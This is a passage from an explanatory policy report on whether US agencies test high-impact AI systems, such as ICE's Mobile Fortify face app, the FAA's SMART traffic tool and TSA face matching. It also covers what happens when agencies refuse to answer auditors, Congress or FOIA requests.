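- develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses

Managers said they had focused over the past year on improving the agency's networks and computing infrastructure, which would prepare it for more advanced tools. The agency agreed to all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close them once managers provide evidence they have carried them out.

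## What do three disputed systems show about testing?

Readers can learn little about what an agency tested from a "yes" in an inventory. Lawmakers and auditors have asked for more detail about a few systems, including a face recognition app for immigration officers, an air traffic planning tool, and the cameras that check airline passengers against their identity documents.

### How Mobile Fortify identifies people

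Mobile Fortify lets ICE officers identify people by pointing a phone at them. CBP developed the app and runs the matching software. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, which draws on an internal privacy document, describes the steps:

1. An officer photographs someone, and the app searches for the face in CBP's Traveler Verification Service.
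2. If no face matches, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search for the prints in a Homeland Security database.
3. The app shows what the government's records contain about a match, such as a name, a date of birth and possible citizenship status.
4. CBP keeps the photographs and prints for 15 years, along with the location, even if nothing matched or the person is a US citizen.

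ICE's facial recognition app uses a face matching system that CBP normally uses on people entering or leaving the country. 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* cited a user manual as showing that the app draws on a bank of 200 million images.

A collection that large makes false matches more likely. Suppose face matching software confuses two strangers once in every ten billion comparisons (an invented figure). If an airport gate compares a stranger with the 300 passengers booked on a flight, it will produce a false match about once in 33 million searches. If an officer searches 200 million images for someone who isn't among them, the same software will produce one about once in 50 searches. A good result at the gate would therefore be little evidence that the software works well on images taken in the street, where bad light and movement also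 make matching harder.

The harm from a false match depends on what the officer does next. The privacy group EPIC and its co-signers (2025) wrote to Homeland Security's chief privacy officer that ICE officers can apparently treat a match as definitive despite contrary evidence. CBP and the airport security agency check identity documents when a match is in doubt. A 2023 department directive barred officers from using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement, and the group and its co-signers asked whether it was still in force.

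The letter also mentions a US citizen whom ICE had wrongly considered deportable because of "biometric confirmation of his identity". The news report on his case appeared in April 2025, a month before Mobile Fortify's start date in ICE's records. If that date is right, the case can't be evidence about the app's accuracy.

### The checks ICE had recorded

ICE's January 2026 inventory entry lists the app as operational since May 20, 2025. ICE labeled the app deployed and high-impact, so it did not claim the exemption for pilots. Its answers show that it had finished little after eight months of use.

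| Check | ICE's answer |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Yes |
| Pre-deployment testing | In progress |
| AI impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | In progress |
| Operator training | In progress |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeals | In progress |
| User feedback | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To be identified during the impact assessment |

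The only completed item was the security authorization, which does not measure whether the app identifies people correctly.

ICE also wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, because CBP owns them and a vendor, NEC, supplies the technology to CBP. CBP filed a separate entry for Mobile Fortify with different answers. The difference can be legitimate, because M-25-21 applies to each use of AI. But CBP's tests at the border, however good, wouldn't establish how often ICE officers get a false match when they use a phone in a parking lot. ICE could have had its officers photograph several hundred volunteers outdoors, some of them in the database and some not, and counted the errors without access to the model.

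### Assess first, or document within a year?

Whether ICE broke the rules in May 2025 depends on how one reads M-25-21, a memorandum OMB had issued 47 days before the app's start date.

On the stricter reading, agencies had to test and assess every new high-impact system before deploying it. Vought called the testing "pre-deployment" and required agencies to complete the impact assessment before use. If this reading is right, ICE was out of compliance from the first day.

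The looser reading relies on the deadline. Vought gave agencies 365 days to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and didn't limit that period to older systems. Under this reading, ICE could have used the app for 318 days, until April 3, 2026, before any of the checks were due.

The stricter reading makes more sense for a new app. A one-year grace period is reasonable for a system that was already running in April 2025, since nobody can go back and test it before its launch. If the grace period also covered later systems, agencies could deploy them for a year without the "pre-deployment" testing. The two provisions could also be read together as requiring agencies to do the testing first but letting them document it later. That reading wouldn't help ICE, which reported that the testing itself was unfinished.

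Still, the looser reading isn't absurd, and it isn't clear which reading OMB adopts. The timing of the launch also helped ICE. The 2024 memorandum's practices had been mandatory since December 2024, so if ICE had launched the app in March 2025, it would have needed to finish the tests first or get a waiver or extension.

By April 2026 the difference no longer mattered, because the year of grace had run out.

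### The privacy paperwork

Privacy officers reviewed Mobile Fortify in a privacy threshold analysis before its launch. EPIC dates the document to May 12, 2025, eight days before the launch, while Biometric Update reports that it was completed in February.

The officers at CBP and ICE found that the app was "privacy sensitive" and required both a privacy impact assessment and a Privacy Act notice, but they concluded that existing documents were sufficient. As a result, ICE had not published a separate assessment of the app when EPIC wrote in November 2025.

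One of those existing documents is a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database. The assessment covers biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal. EPIC objects that officers use Mobile Fortify on anyone they encounter. According to the threshold analysis, ICE was expected to collect data from people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". The analysis also acknowledged that people can't decline a scan and that officers give them no privacy notice when photographing them.

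Agencies often add a new tool to an existing assessment, which is reasonable when the tool does the same thing to the same people. ICE could offer that defense and point out that the privacy officers relied on more than one older document. The defense is much less convincing here, because an assessment of known suspects doesn't cover what happens to a bystander whose photograph the government will keep for 15 years.

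Biometric Update goes further and argues that the law requires a separate assessment and notice. A court could well agree, but it isn't clear that any has ruled on the question.

### The questions from Congress

Members of both chambers asked about accuracy. Three Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that ICE had deployed the app "while still in beta testing", meaning users were still trying out an unfinished version. They asked how accurate the app was, how often officers used it and what legal basis ICE had for scanning people away from the border.

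In the Senate, Edward Markey wrote to ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, on September 11, 2025. He demanded that ICE stop using the app and asked for answers by October 2. None came. On November 3, Markey and three colleagues repeated the demand and set a new deadline of November 10. Senator Markey's office (2025) published their main questions:

- Who built the app, and when did ICE begin using it?
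- Did ICE test the app's accuracy before deploying it?
- Did ICE review its legal authority to use the app?
- What policies govern its use, and will ICE commit to ending it?

It isn't clear whether ICE ever replied, but some of the answers appeared in its January inventory, which named NEC, gave a start date and listed the testing as unfinished. The inventory form has no question about legal review, so the public still doesn't know whether a government lawyer considered street scans before the launch.

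### Mobile Fortify after the deadline

When Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, FedScoop did not name Mobile Fortify among the systems the department had retired or relabeled. It isn't clear whether ICE has since finished testing the app. Even if it has, the testing came too late to help the people officers had already scanned.

ICE's face recognition may also be spreading to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies access to an app that verifies immigration status. Later that month, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a Homeland Security document with plans to issue the technology to local police. The technology may be Mobile Fortify or a different app.

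If it is the same one, ICE should ask whether the expansion counts as a significant modification that requires a new assessment. Local officers have different training and stop people for different reasons, and M-25-21 doesn't bind their departments.

### How SMART plans air traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) system on September 21, 2026, starting with the airspace around Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International.

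The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a cloud-based system that gives the agency and airlines a shared view of traffic before flights depart. The system analyzes schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts where traffic will build up, and recommends routes and departure times.

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) explains that FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The center sends them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. Controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

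Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract that the FAA awarded in June. According to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, the FAA was planning an operational demonstration in high-level airspace, where planes cruise between airports, and would expand the system as it validated the process.

### The FAA's own safety procedure

The FAA doesn't need OMB's memorandum to know how to check a new tool. FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* sets out how the agency's air traffic branch manages safety risk. Before a change, staff work through five steps:

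1. Describe the system and the change.
2. Identify what could go wrong.
3. Analyze how severe each hazard would be and how likely it is.
4. Assess whether the risk is acceptable.
5. Reduce the risk where necessary, and monitor the result.

One hazard for SMART might be outdated weather data. Suppose a team of controllers can handle 15 aircraft in its block of airspace. SMART predicts 11, so managers approve three extra flights. Then a storm that wasn't in the data pushes six more aircraft into the block, bringing the total to 20. The software hasn't directed any aircraft, but it has made the controllers' work harder during the storm.

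Staff could test for this by running SMART on old data from stormy days and comparing its predictions with the actual traffic. They could also cut off some data streams during the test to see whether the system warns its users or keeps presenting outdated advice as current.

A finished safety analysis of this kind would cover much of the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. The analysis would also include the likelihood of each hazard, which M-25-21 does not expressly require, but might not cover the software's costs or the quality of its training data.

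The FAA doesn't appear to have published such an analysis for SMART. In an October 9 letter released by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), lawmakers asked whether staff had completed and signed a safety risk document and whether anyone had waived or shortened a review to meet the launch date. They also asked who, if anyone, had formally approved SMART for operational use.

### From a trial to the whole country

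The letter described a 90-day evaluation that was supposed to precede nationwide deployment, but the FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route control centers after 50 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21 | The FAA launches SMART around Washington |
| October 9 | More than two dozen lawmakers ask for a pause, with answers by October 19 |
| October 13 | 23 House Democrats ask GAO for an audit |
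| November 10 | The FAA expands SMART nationwide |
| November 13 | A telecommunications failure stops flights across the country for nearly five hours |
| November 24 | 24 House Democrats ask for proof of validation by November 30 |

When the FAA announced the expansion, it reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The total saving of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons was modest but useful for a limited trial.

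These figures measure benefits, not safety, and they depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. The announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as one in 60 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The FAA would learn more by checking how many of the thousands of predictions SMART makes each day were right.

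An early expansion can be justified if a trial goes unusually well by criteria the agency set beforehand. The October letter included questions about which measurements would determine whether the trial had succeeded and who would judge it. Without those answers, outsiders can't tell whether SMART met its targets early or the FAA dropped the rest of the evaluation.

The controllers' union also complained that the FAA had not consulted it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The lawmakers had heard from several sources that safety staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. If so, the trial may have begun before staff knew what to look for.

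### Does human control settle the matter?

The government's main answer is that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America" (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). He has also called the tool essentially "dumb AI". The FAA says its specialists validate the tool's recommendations before passing them on.

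A wrong forecast from SMART has to get past the specialists, the command center and a local manager before it affects a flight, and even then a controller can see the aircraft on a screen. A mistake is therefore far less dangerous than it would be in software that steered planes directly.

But the specialists check individual outputs in use, which is different from testing the system in advance. They may also come to trust the system too much. The October letter cites research showing that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked, and the country is short of controllers. The FAA could measure this by recording how often managers reject a recommendation, or by giving them deliberately bad ones in a simulator.

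OMB presumes that traffic control systems are high-impact, and its definition of high-impact applies whether or not a person oversees the AI. The FAA could plausibly argue that SMART only supports planning and isn't a principal basis for any decision that affects safety, but it would have to put that argument in a written determination. The lawmakers asked for either that determination or proof of the tests and the impact assessment.

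The FAA might instead have treated the Washington launch as an exempt pilot. That would have been defensible in September, but not after the agency expanded SMART to every en route center, because a pilot must be limited in scale.

### The lawmakers' case against SMART

The House Democrats made a weaker criticism in their letter to GAO when they worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a generative model invents facts, and the FAA's descriptions suggest that SMART mainly makes predictions from data. Predictions can be just as wrong, but testers check them for different faults. The October letter included a sensible question about which models the system uses.

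The ground stop on November 13 is also poor evidence against the tool. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That is the agency's own conclusion, but it is consistent with a telecommunications failure. The lawmakers' underlying question, how controllers would manage if SMART itself went down, is stronger than the example.

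Private explanations may have reassured some critics. Representative Don Beyer, who had called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched, said that "a good conversation" with the FAA's head had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he still helped lead the letter asking for a pause, and said the agency must show through "independently verified testing" that the technology is safe.

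### SMART in December 2026

The FAA expanded the tool instead of pausing it as lawmakers had asked. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, had reported the request and its October 19 deadline four weeks before the expansion.

*Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that 23 members of the House transportation committee asked GAO's acting head, Orice Brown, to examine the FAA's safety risk work on SMART, its deployment strategy and the numerical measures it uses to evaluate the tool. A GAO review could examine evidence beyond the public statements, but it isn't clear whether GAO has agreed to do one.

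In their November letter, House Democrats wrote that they had yet to receive "any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. They asked which data the agency had used and cited reports that it may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. It isn't clear whether the FAA met their November 30 deadline.

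The public evidence doesn't show whether the FAA has a thorough safety analysis that it hasn't shared, or whether it expanded the system based on 180 rerouted flights.

### Face matching at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, uses a simpler kind of face recognition than Mobile Fortify. A camera at the checkpoint photographs a passenger, and software compares the picture with the one on the passenger's identity document, so it doesn't have to search millions of other people's photos. Passengers can opt out, and an officer handles any mismatch.

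DHS has published test results for its facial recognition technology. According to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*, the department's fully operational systems, such as identity checks on travelers at ports of entry, worked more than 99% of the time on average. The testers included the department's science staff and a specialist laboratory in Maryland. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported similarly favorable results for TSA.

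That is much better evidence than exists for Mobile Fortify, but an average above 99% combines two very different errors. The software can fail to recognize a genuine passenger, in which case an officer spends a minute checking the document, or it can accept an impostor, who may then board a plane under a false name. If a million passengers included ten impostors, the software could accept all ten and its overall accuracy would fall by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

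Privacy protection can also make testing harder. Nextgov reported that the system normally deletes passengers' photographs after a match, although TSA can change it to log data for tests. Without saved photographs, the agency can't check later which matches were wrong. Logging data for a short test at a few airports, with clear notice to passengers, would probably be a fair compromise.

### The inspector general's audit

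In November 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked Homeland Security's inspector general to look into TSA's use of face recognition. The office had opened an audit by early February 2025 (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA’s use of facial recognition technology*). It published a summary in September 2026.

The auditors found a "significant weakness" in the technology's ability to protect passengers' data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, an analysis by Cope and Ladun (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that a vendor could access and extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge.

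The finding that the vendor could take the images undercuts the assurance about deletion, since a vendor could copy an image before the system erases it. The finding doesn't show that the vendor took any images. It does show why an accuracy test can't replace a security review, since the software could match every face correctly while someone copied the passports.

Cope and Ladun write that the detailed findings are classified, so the public knows about the privacy weakness but can't read what, if anything, the auditors concluded about how well the matching works. The best public evidence on accuracy is still the department's own testing, which the audit's published findings neither confirm nor contradict.

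Some of this secrecy is sensible, since impostors could learn from a detailed report which disguises work. There is less reason to withhold an overall error rate, or to keep details of the vendor's access secret once TSA has fixed the problem.

### Why three cases can't give a rate

These three systems are a poor basis for estimating how many agencies test their AI. They are in the news because they worried people, and Congress seldom writes letters about well-tested scheduling tools. Two of the three also belong to Homeland Security, whose work is unusually contentious.

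The evidence is also stronger in some cases than in others. The FAA's silence is weak evidence because an agency can withhold a good test report. The TSA audit is stronger evidence on privacy because people outside the program examined the system, but the public still does not know how accurate the system is. The evidence on Mobile Fortify is the most damaging, and it comes from ICE itself, which recorded that it had not finished any of the required practices after eight months of scanning people.

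One such case shows that the rules can fail to stop an agency from deploying a high-impact system before testing it. To estimate how often that happens, auditors would need to pick high-impact uses at random and ask for the test reports. If 15 of 60 had no adequate report, the auditors could estimate that a quarter of all high-impact uses lacked one, with a plausible range of about 16% to 37%.

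## What happens when an agency does not answer questions about testing?

An agency can usually leave questions about testing unanswered and keep using the AI. Whether it faces any consequences depends on who asked.

When agencies don't answer, it is also harder to find out how common untested systems are. Suppose auditors ask for the test reports on 60 high-impact uses. Agencies respond for 40 of them, and ten of those have no adequate report. The share of all 60 without an adequate report could be anywhere from 17% (10 of 60), if the other 20 all have one, to 50% (30 of 60), if none of them does.

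### Four situations that look alike

When the public sees no test results for a high-impact system, it is usually in one of these situations:

- **The agency did no test.** Unless the use is a pilot or has a waiver, the agency has broken M-25-21 and must safely stop using the AI.
- **The agency tested the system but didn't write up the test.** The system may work well, but the agency still hasn't met its duty to document the minimum practices. Nobody can check the result or compare it with a later version.
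- **The agency has results and is withholding them.** It may have followed every rule, and the results may be good or bad.
- **The agency hasn't replied.** Any of the other three may be true, or a draft answer may be waiting for a lawyer's approval.

An agency's silence is weak evidence that it didn't test a tool. Suppose a senator writes to ask whether an agency tested a tool, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. Agencies that tested their tools answer such letters 40% of the time, and those that did no testing answer 20% of the time (both figures are invented). If the agency doesn't reply, the senator's estimate should fall only to 43%.

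Narrow questions are harder to avoid because an agency can give the date of a test, the number of cases and the name of the office that ran it without revealing how the system performed. If the agency withholds even these details, the need to keep results secret can't fully explain its refusal.

### Who can demand an answer?

| Who asks | Must the agency answer? | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
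| Individual members of Congress | Generally no | Another letter, or publicity |
| A congressional committee | Yes, if it issues a valid subpoena | A contempt vote or a lawsuit |
| GAO | Yes, under 31 U.S.C. 716 | A formal demand, a report to Congress, then a lawsuit |
| The agency's inspector general | Yes, under 5 U.S.C. 406 | A report to the agency's head and to Congress |
| Anyone, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Yes, under 5 U.S.C. 552, unless an exemption applies | An appeal, then a lawsuit |
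| A journalist | No | A story saying that the agency did not comment |

### Letters and subpoenas

ICE could miss the senators' deadlines on Mobile Fortify without any legal penalty, because a letter from individual members is only a request. One unusual exception is 5 U.S.C. 2954, under which an agency "shall" supply information if seven members of the House Oversight Committee or five members of the Senate's homeland security committee ask for it. That would let a minority party demand test reports without the chair's help, but it isn't clear that courts would enforce it. An appeals court let such a lawsuit proceed in 2020. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but vacated the ruling in 2023 after the lawmakers dropped their suit.

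A committee can follow an unanswered letter with a subpoena, though the letter itself has no more legal force than one from an individual member. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who willfully defies a valid congressional subpoena commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail. The full House or Senate votes to refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the Justice Department. The department's policy is not to prosecute officials who withhold material because the president has claimed executive privilege. It declined to prosecute Attorney General William Barr in 2019 and Attorney General Merrick Garland in 2024, under presidents of different parties.

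A House committee can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. A suit over Justice Department records on a failed operation against gun trafficking began in 2012 and ended in a settlement in 2019. An agency could replace an AI system several times in that time.

### GAO's right to see records

GAO doesn't need a subpoena to get records from an agency. Section 712 of title 31 directs GAO's head, the Comptroller General, to investigate all matters related to the use of public money (Counsel Stack, *Investigating the use of public money*). Section 716 authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records this work requires, and to sue for them (govinfo). GAO traces agencies' duty to supply information to the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921.

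If an agency doesn't make a record available within a reasonable time, section 716 provides for these steps:

1. The Comptroller General sends the agency's head a written request that states GAO's authority and its reason for wanting the record.
2. The agency's head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, OMB, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
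4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in federal court in Washington. Anyone who disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt.

GAO can't sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically exempts, according to the law's text on Justia, a legal website. The president or OMB's director can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Vought, the OMB director who signed M-25-21, could therefore block a suit over some of the records that would show whether agencies follow it.

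GAO's best-known attempt to use this power failed. In 2001 it was reviewing an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, whose counsel disputed GAO's authority to do so. GAO sent Cheney a formal request under section 716 that July and later sued. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), a judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had suffered no personal injury and Congress had neither issued a subpoena nor expressly authorized the suit. GAO didn't appeal. In 2017 Congress expressly authorized such suits. That should help GAO, though a court could still find that the Constitution doesn't allow them.

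### Inspectors general

Inspectors general have the easiest access because they work inside the agency. Under 5 U.S.C. 406, they are entitled to timely access to all its records unless a statute expressly limits that access. They can also subpoena outside companies, such as AI vendors. They use these powers to look for things the public doesn't know to ask about, such as the Small Business Administration's unlisted fraud detection pilot.

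Inspectors general can't fine an official who refuses to answer questions or order the agency to stop using a system. They report the refusal to Congress and to the agency's head, who may be responsible for it. Inspectors general at some departments also face special limits. At Homeland Security, 5 U.S.C. 417 lets the secretary stop an audit to protect certain intelligence or criminal investigations, though Congress then gets a written explanation.

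### FOIA requests

The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to request agency records, but it doesn't require agencies to answer questions. An agency can ignore the question "Did you test this tool?" but has to search its records if someone requests "the test plan, test results and AI impact assessment". It generally has 20 working days to say what it will release. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue without first appealing to the agency.

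Agencies are most likely to withhold test reports under five of the nine exemptions, which cover:

- properly classified national security information
- information that another statute protects
- trade secrets and confidential business information, such as details of a vendor's model
- internal deliberations and legal advice
- law enforcement records that would reveal techniques and help people evade the law

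An agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. It might black out the staff's recommendation on whether to buy a tool but release the tool's error rate. In a lawsuit, the agency has to justify each exemption it claims, and the judge can read the records privately.

FOIA is also the public's best way to tell the four situations apart. If an agency searches properly and finds no test report, either it didn't run a test or it didn't write up the results. If it lists a report as withheld, the report exists. The index in the lawsuit over the frontier-model framework showed at least that 30 secret records existed. But an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, and then the requester learns almost nothing.

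FOIA doesn't cover the whole executive branch; for example, it excludes White House staff who only advise the president. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reported in October 2026 that the Supreme Court would review an order for limited evidence-gathering on whether DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, is an agency subject to FOIA. Until the courts settle that, people who want records of DOGE's own AI tools may spend years arguing over whether FOIA applies.

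### GAO's audit of six agencies

The best-documented recent refusal concerned DOGE's access to data, not AI testing. President Trump's order creating DOGE told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and systems. Lawmakers asked GAO what DOGE's teams could see and whether agencies had made the teams follow security rules. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), report GAO-26-108192, describes an audit from March 2025 to September 2026 in which GAO could not fully answer either question for any of the six agencies it examined.

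| Agency | Answer on DOGE's access to systems | Answer on security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Partial | Six team members had a privacy briefing, and four completed security training |
| Department of Education | Partial | Five of six team members signed the rules of behavior |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Partial | One background check was under way, and another dated from 2017 |
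| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration | None | None |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | None | None |

The four agencies that gave partial answers reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, including some that held personal information. But GAO could not determine whether team members could view or change that information. The SEC also didn't confirm that the person checked in 2017 had passed.

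GAO found that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected the data, but it did not find that the teams had misused it. The four situations apply here too. The two CFPB team members with no record of security training may have skipped it or taken it without a record, or the bureau may have certificates that it did not send.

### The agencies' reasons

NOAA and the SEC challenged GAO's authority. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also notes that two of the agencies did so. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO can't audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking minority-party member. GAO answered that it had "ample statutory authority", and it seems to be right about the statute. According to its protocols for working with agencies, GAO can evaluate a program when either chamber orders it,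 when a committee asks, or on the Comptroller General's own initiative. So it shouldn't matter that a ranking member suggested the audit.

Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reports that the CFPB, the SEC and the Education Department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information in resisting GAO's requests for records. GAO replied that neither reason diminished its right to the records. The CFPB had already used the lawsuit argument in an earlier review of its reorganization, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Vixio's *Competing Reports on CFPB Downsizing Signal Continued Volatility for Regulated Firms* reported that bureau officials declined to meet the auditors, and that GAO insisted litigation does not limit its right of access under section 716.

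According to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a blog post on the report, Education did not want to hand over personal information about DOGE staff without a guarantee of confidentiality, and the SEC believed the law protected some information from disclosure to GAO. GAO answered that it must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency's head does, and that it had obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies before.

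The CFPB also complained of an "undue burden on its operations". According to Bureaucracy Times, the CFPB called the audit a "fishing expedition" and turned down GAO's offer of a final meeting to resolve their disagreements. GAO replied that none of the agencies' reasons changed its right of access.

The other two agencies gave no reason. The same blog reports that GAO asked the Small Business Administration repeatedly between May 2025 and February 2026. GAO asked Veterans Affairs from April 2025 until May 2026, and in June the department confirmed that it would not answer or explain why. It isn't clear whether GAO has sent any of the six agencies the formal request that starts the 20-day period.

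### What GAO learned where it got in

Two other agencies let GAO examine their records on DOGE, with very different results. In *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), GAO reported that the Treasury's payments bureau had not fully applied its security and privacy controls. As a result, a DOGE team member had not properly secured some information. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau had carried out none by September.

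At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff used the personnel systems they had asked for between April 16 and July 25, 2025. But GAO notes that a whistleblower had alleged that people who arrived in March improperly accessed the board's case files. The finding doesn't cover March or the case files, so it doesn't settle the allegation.

These cases also show why nobody should assume that an agency that doesn't answer has a problem. Of the two agencies that opened their records, one had a problem and the other, within those limits, did not.

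An agency that refuses to answer questions on one subject may still answer them on another. Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the government's high-impact AI uses, told GAO nothing about DOGE's access, but its officials spoke to GAO's auditors for the April 2026 report on AI purchases.

### How common is this?

GAO met similar resistance while preparing its August 2026 report on DOGE's staffing. White House officials said DOGE staff had received the same ethics and records training as their colleagues, but GAO got no response when it asked for records of that training. FedScoop reported that ten agencies answered late or not at all. According to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, nine agencies sent detailed answers, and GAO said the vast majority of agencies still cooperate with it.

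The problem predates this administration. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the Biden administration's Education Department "regularly delayed" information GAO was entitled to. Members of Congress had to intervene, and GAO then exposed errors that had led to 432,000 fewer people applying for student aid. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told NOTUS that OMB was cooperating less than before and no longer held its usual meetings with GAO.

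Agencies and auditors may disagree about whether a question has been answered. In one dispute over access, the Daily Herald quoted a health department spokeswoman as saying the department had provided "extensive information", including several batches of documents. GAO said it was still trying to resolve "outstanding access issues". Both statements can be true if the department sent many documents but not the ones GAO wanted.

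### The Social Security Administration's assurance

An agency can also reply without answering the questions asked. In July 2026, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden complained to Social Security Administration head Frank Bisignano about 14 months of "inadequate responses" on DOGE (Bracken 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*).

At a hearing in March 2025, Bisignano promised Whitehouse a "total review" of the agency's databases. The senators asked for an update that November. In January 2026 the agency replied that its systems and data were "secure and managed under strict security protocols". Days later, a court filing showed that DOGE staff had mishandled personal information and violated a court order. One of them had sent people outside the agency an encrypted file believed to hold the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The senators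 wrote that the agency still did not know for certain what was in the file.

They also wrote that the agency had refused to give them unredacted material on a voter-data complaint, and that Bisignano had not answered their questions about a whistleblower's allegations. They repeated their earlier questions and gave him until the end of July to answer. It isn't clear whether he replied.

The January assurance gave no dates or test results, so the senators could not check it. A statement that an agency's AI is "rigorously tested" would be just as hard to check without those details. The law offers little protection against such statements. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly mislead a committee's investigation, but the statute covers less of what an agency tells individual members. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that a phrase like "strict security protocols" was false.

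### When is an agency right to withhold results?

What happens depends largely on who is asking. An agency has good reason to withhold part of a test report from the public if people could use it to exploit the system's weak points, but that risk does little to justify withholding it from an auditor who must keep it confidential.

Congress wrote this difference into law. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(d), FOIA's exemptions are "not authority to withhold information from Congress", although agencies often apply them to requests from individual members. The Privacy Act lets agencies disclose personal records to GAO and to committees acting within their jurisdiction. The Department of Education may still have wanted a written promise of confidentiality, but the Privacy Act was not a reason to refuse.

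A lawsuit justifies withholding the lawyers' advice about the case, but not the results of a routine accuracy test that engineers ran before anybody sued. The other side may be able to obtain those results through the court anyway.

An agency can fairly object that a request for every email about AI is too burdensome. That objection is hard to accept when the request is for one test report on a high-impact system, because M-25-21 already requires the agency to document its testing. If the agency needs weeks to find the report, the officials running the system probably aren't using it.

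Agencies can almost always disclose whether they tested a system and when. The main exception is a system whose existence is secret.

### Can the agency keep using the system?

No general rule requires an agency to pause an AI system because the agency hasn't answered a question about testing. M-25-21's rule on stopping AI use applies only to high-impact uses that don't comply, and an agency's refusal to discuss a use doesn't trigger it. The memorandum also sets no penalty for ignoring OMB's requests for records.

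The legal routes in the table can produce records, but they don't make an agency pause its use of an AI system. Suppose a group sues under FOIA and, after two years, learns that an agency never tested its fraud-detection tool. The group still can't enforce M-25-21 in court, so the agency could keep using the tool.

A good argument against an automatic pause is that any of the 535 members of Congress could shut down a hospital's alarm software by sending more letters than its staff could answer. But under the present rules, an agency faces no penalty for delay, and an agency with bad results benefits most from it. The fraud tool in the earlier example wrongly suspends 49,500 honest claims a year. If its agency went 18 months without answering, as the six agencies did with GAO, the tool would wrongly suspend about 74,000 claims in that time.

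## What could oversight bodies require?

OMB could require civilian agencies to prove that they tested their AI systems, without any new law. Congress could make that requirement permanent and withhold money from agencies that ignore it. Auditors can examine the evidence behind a test, or report that there isn't any, but they can't order an agency to stop using a system.

### What OMB can do now

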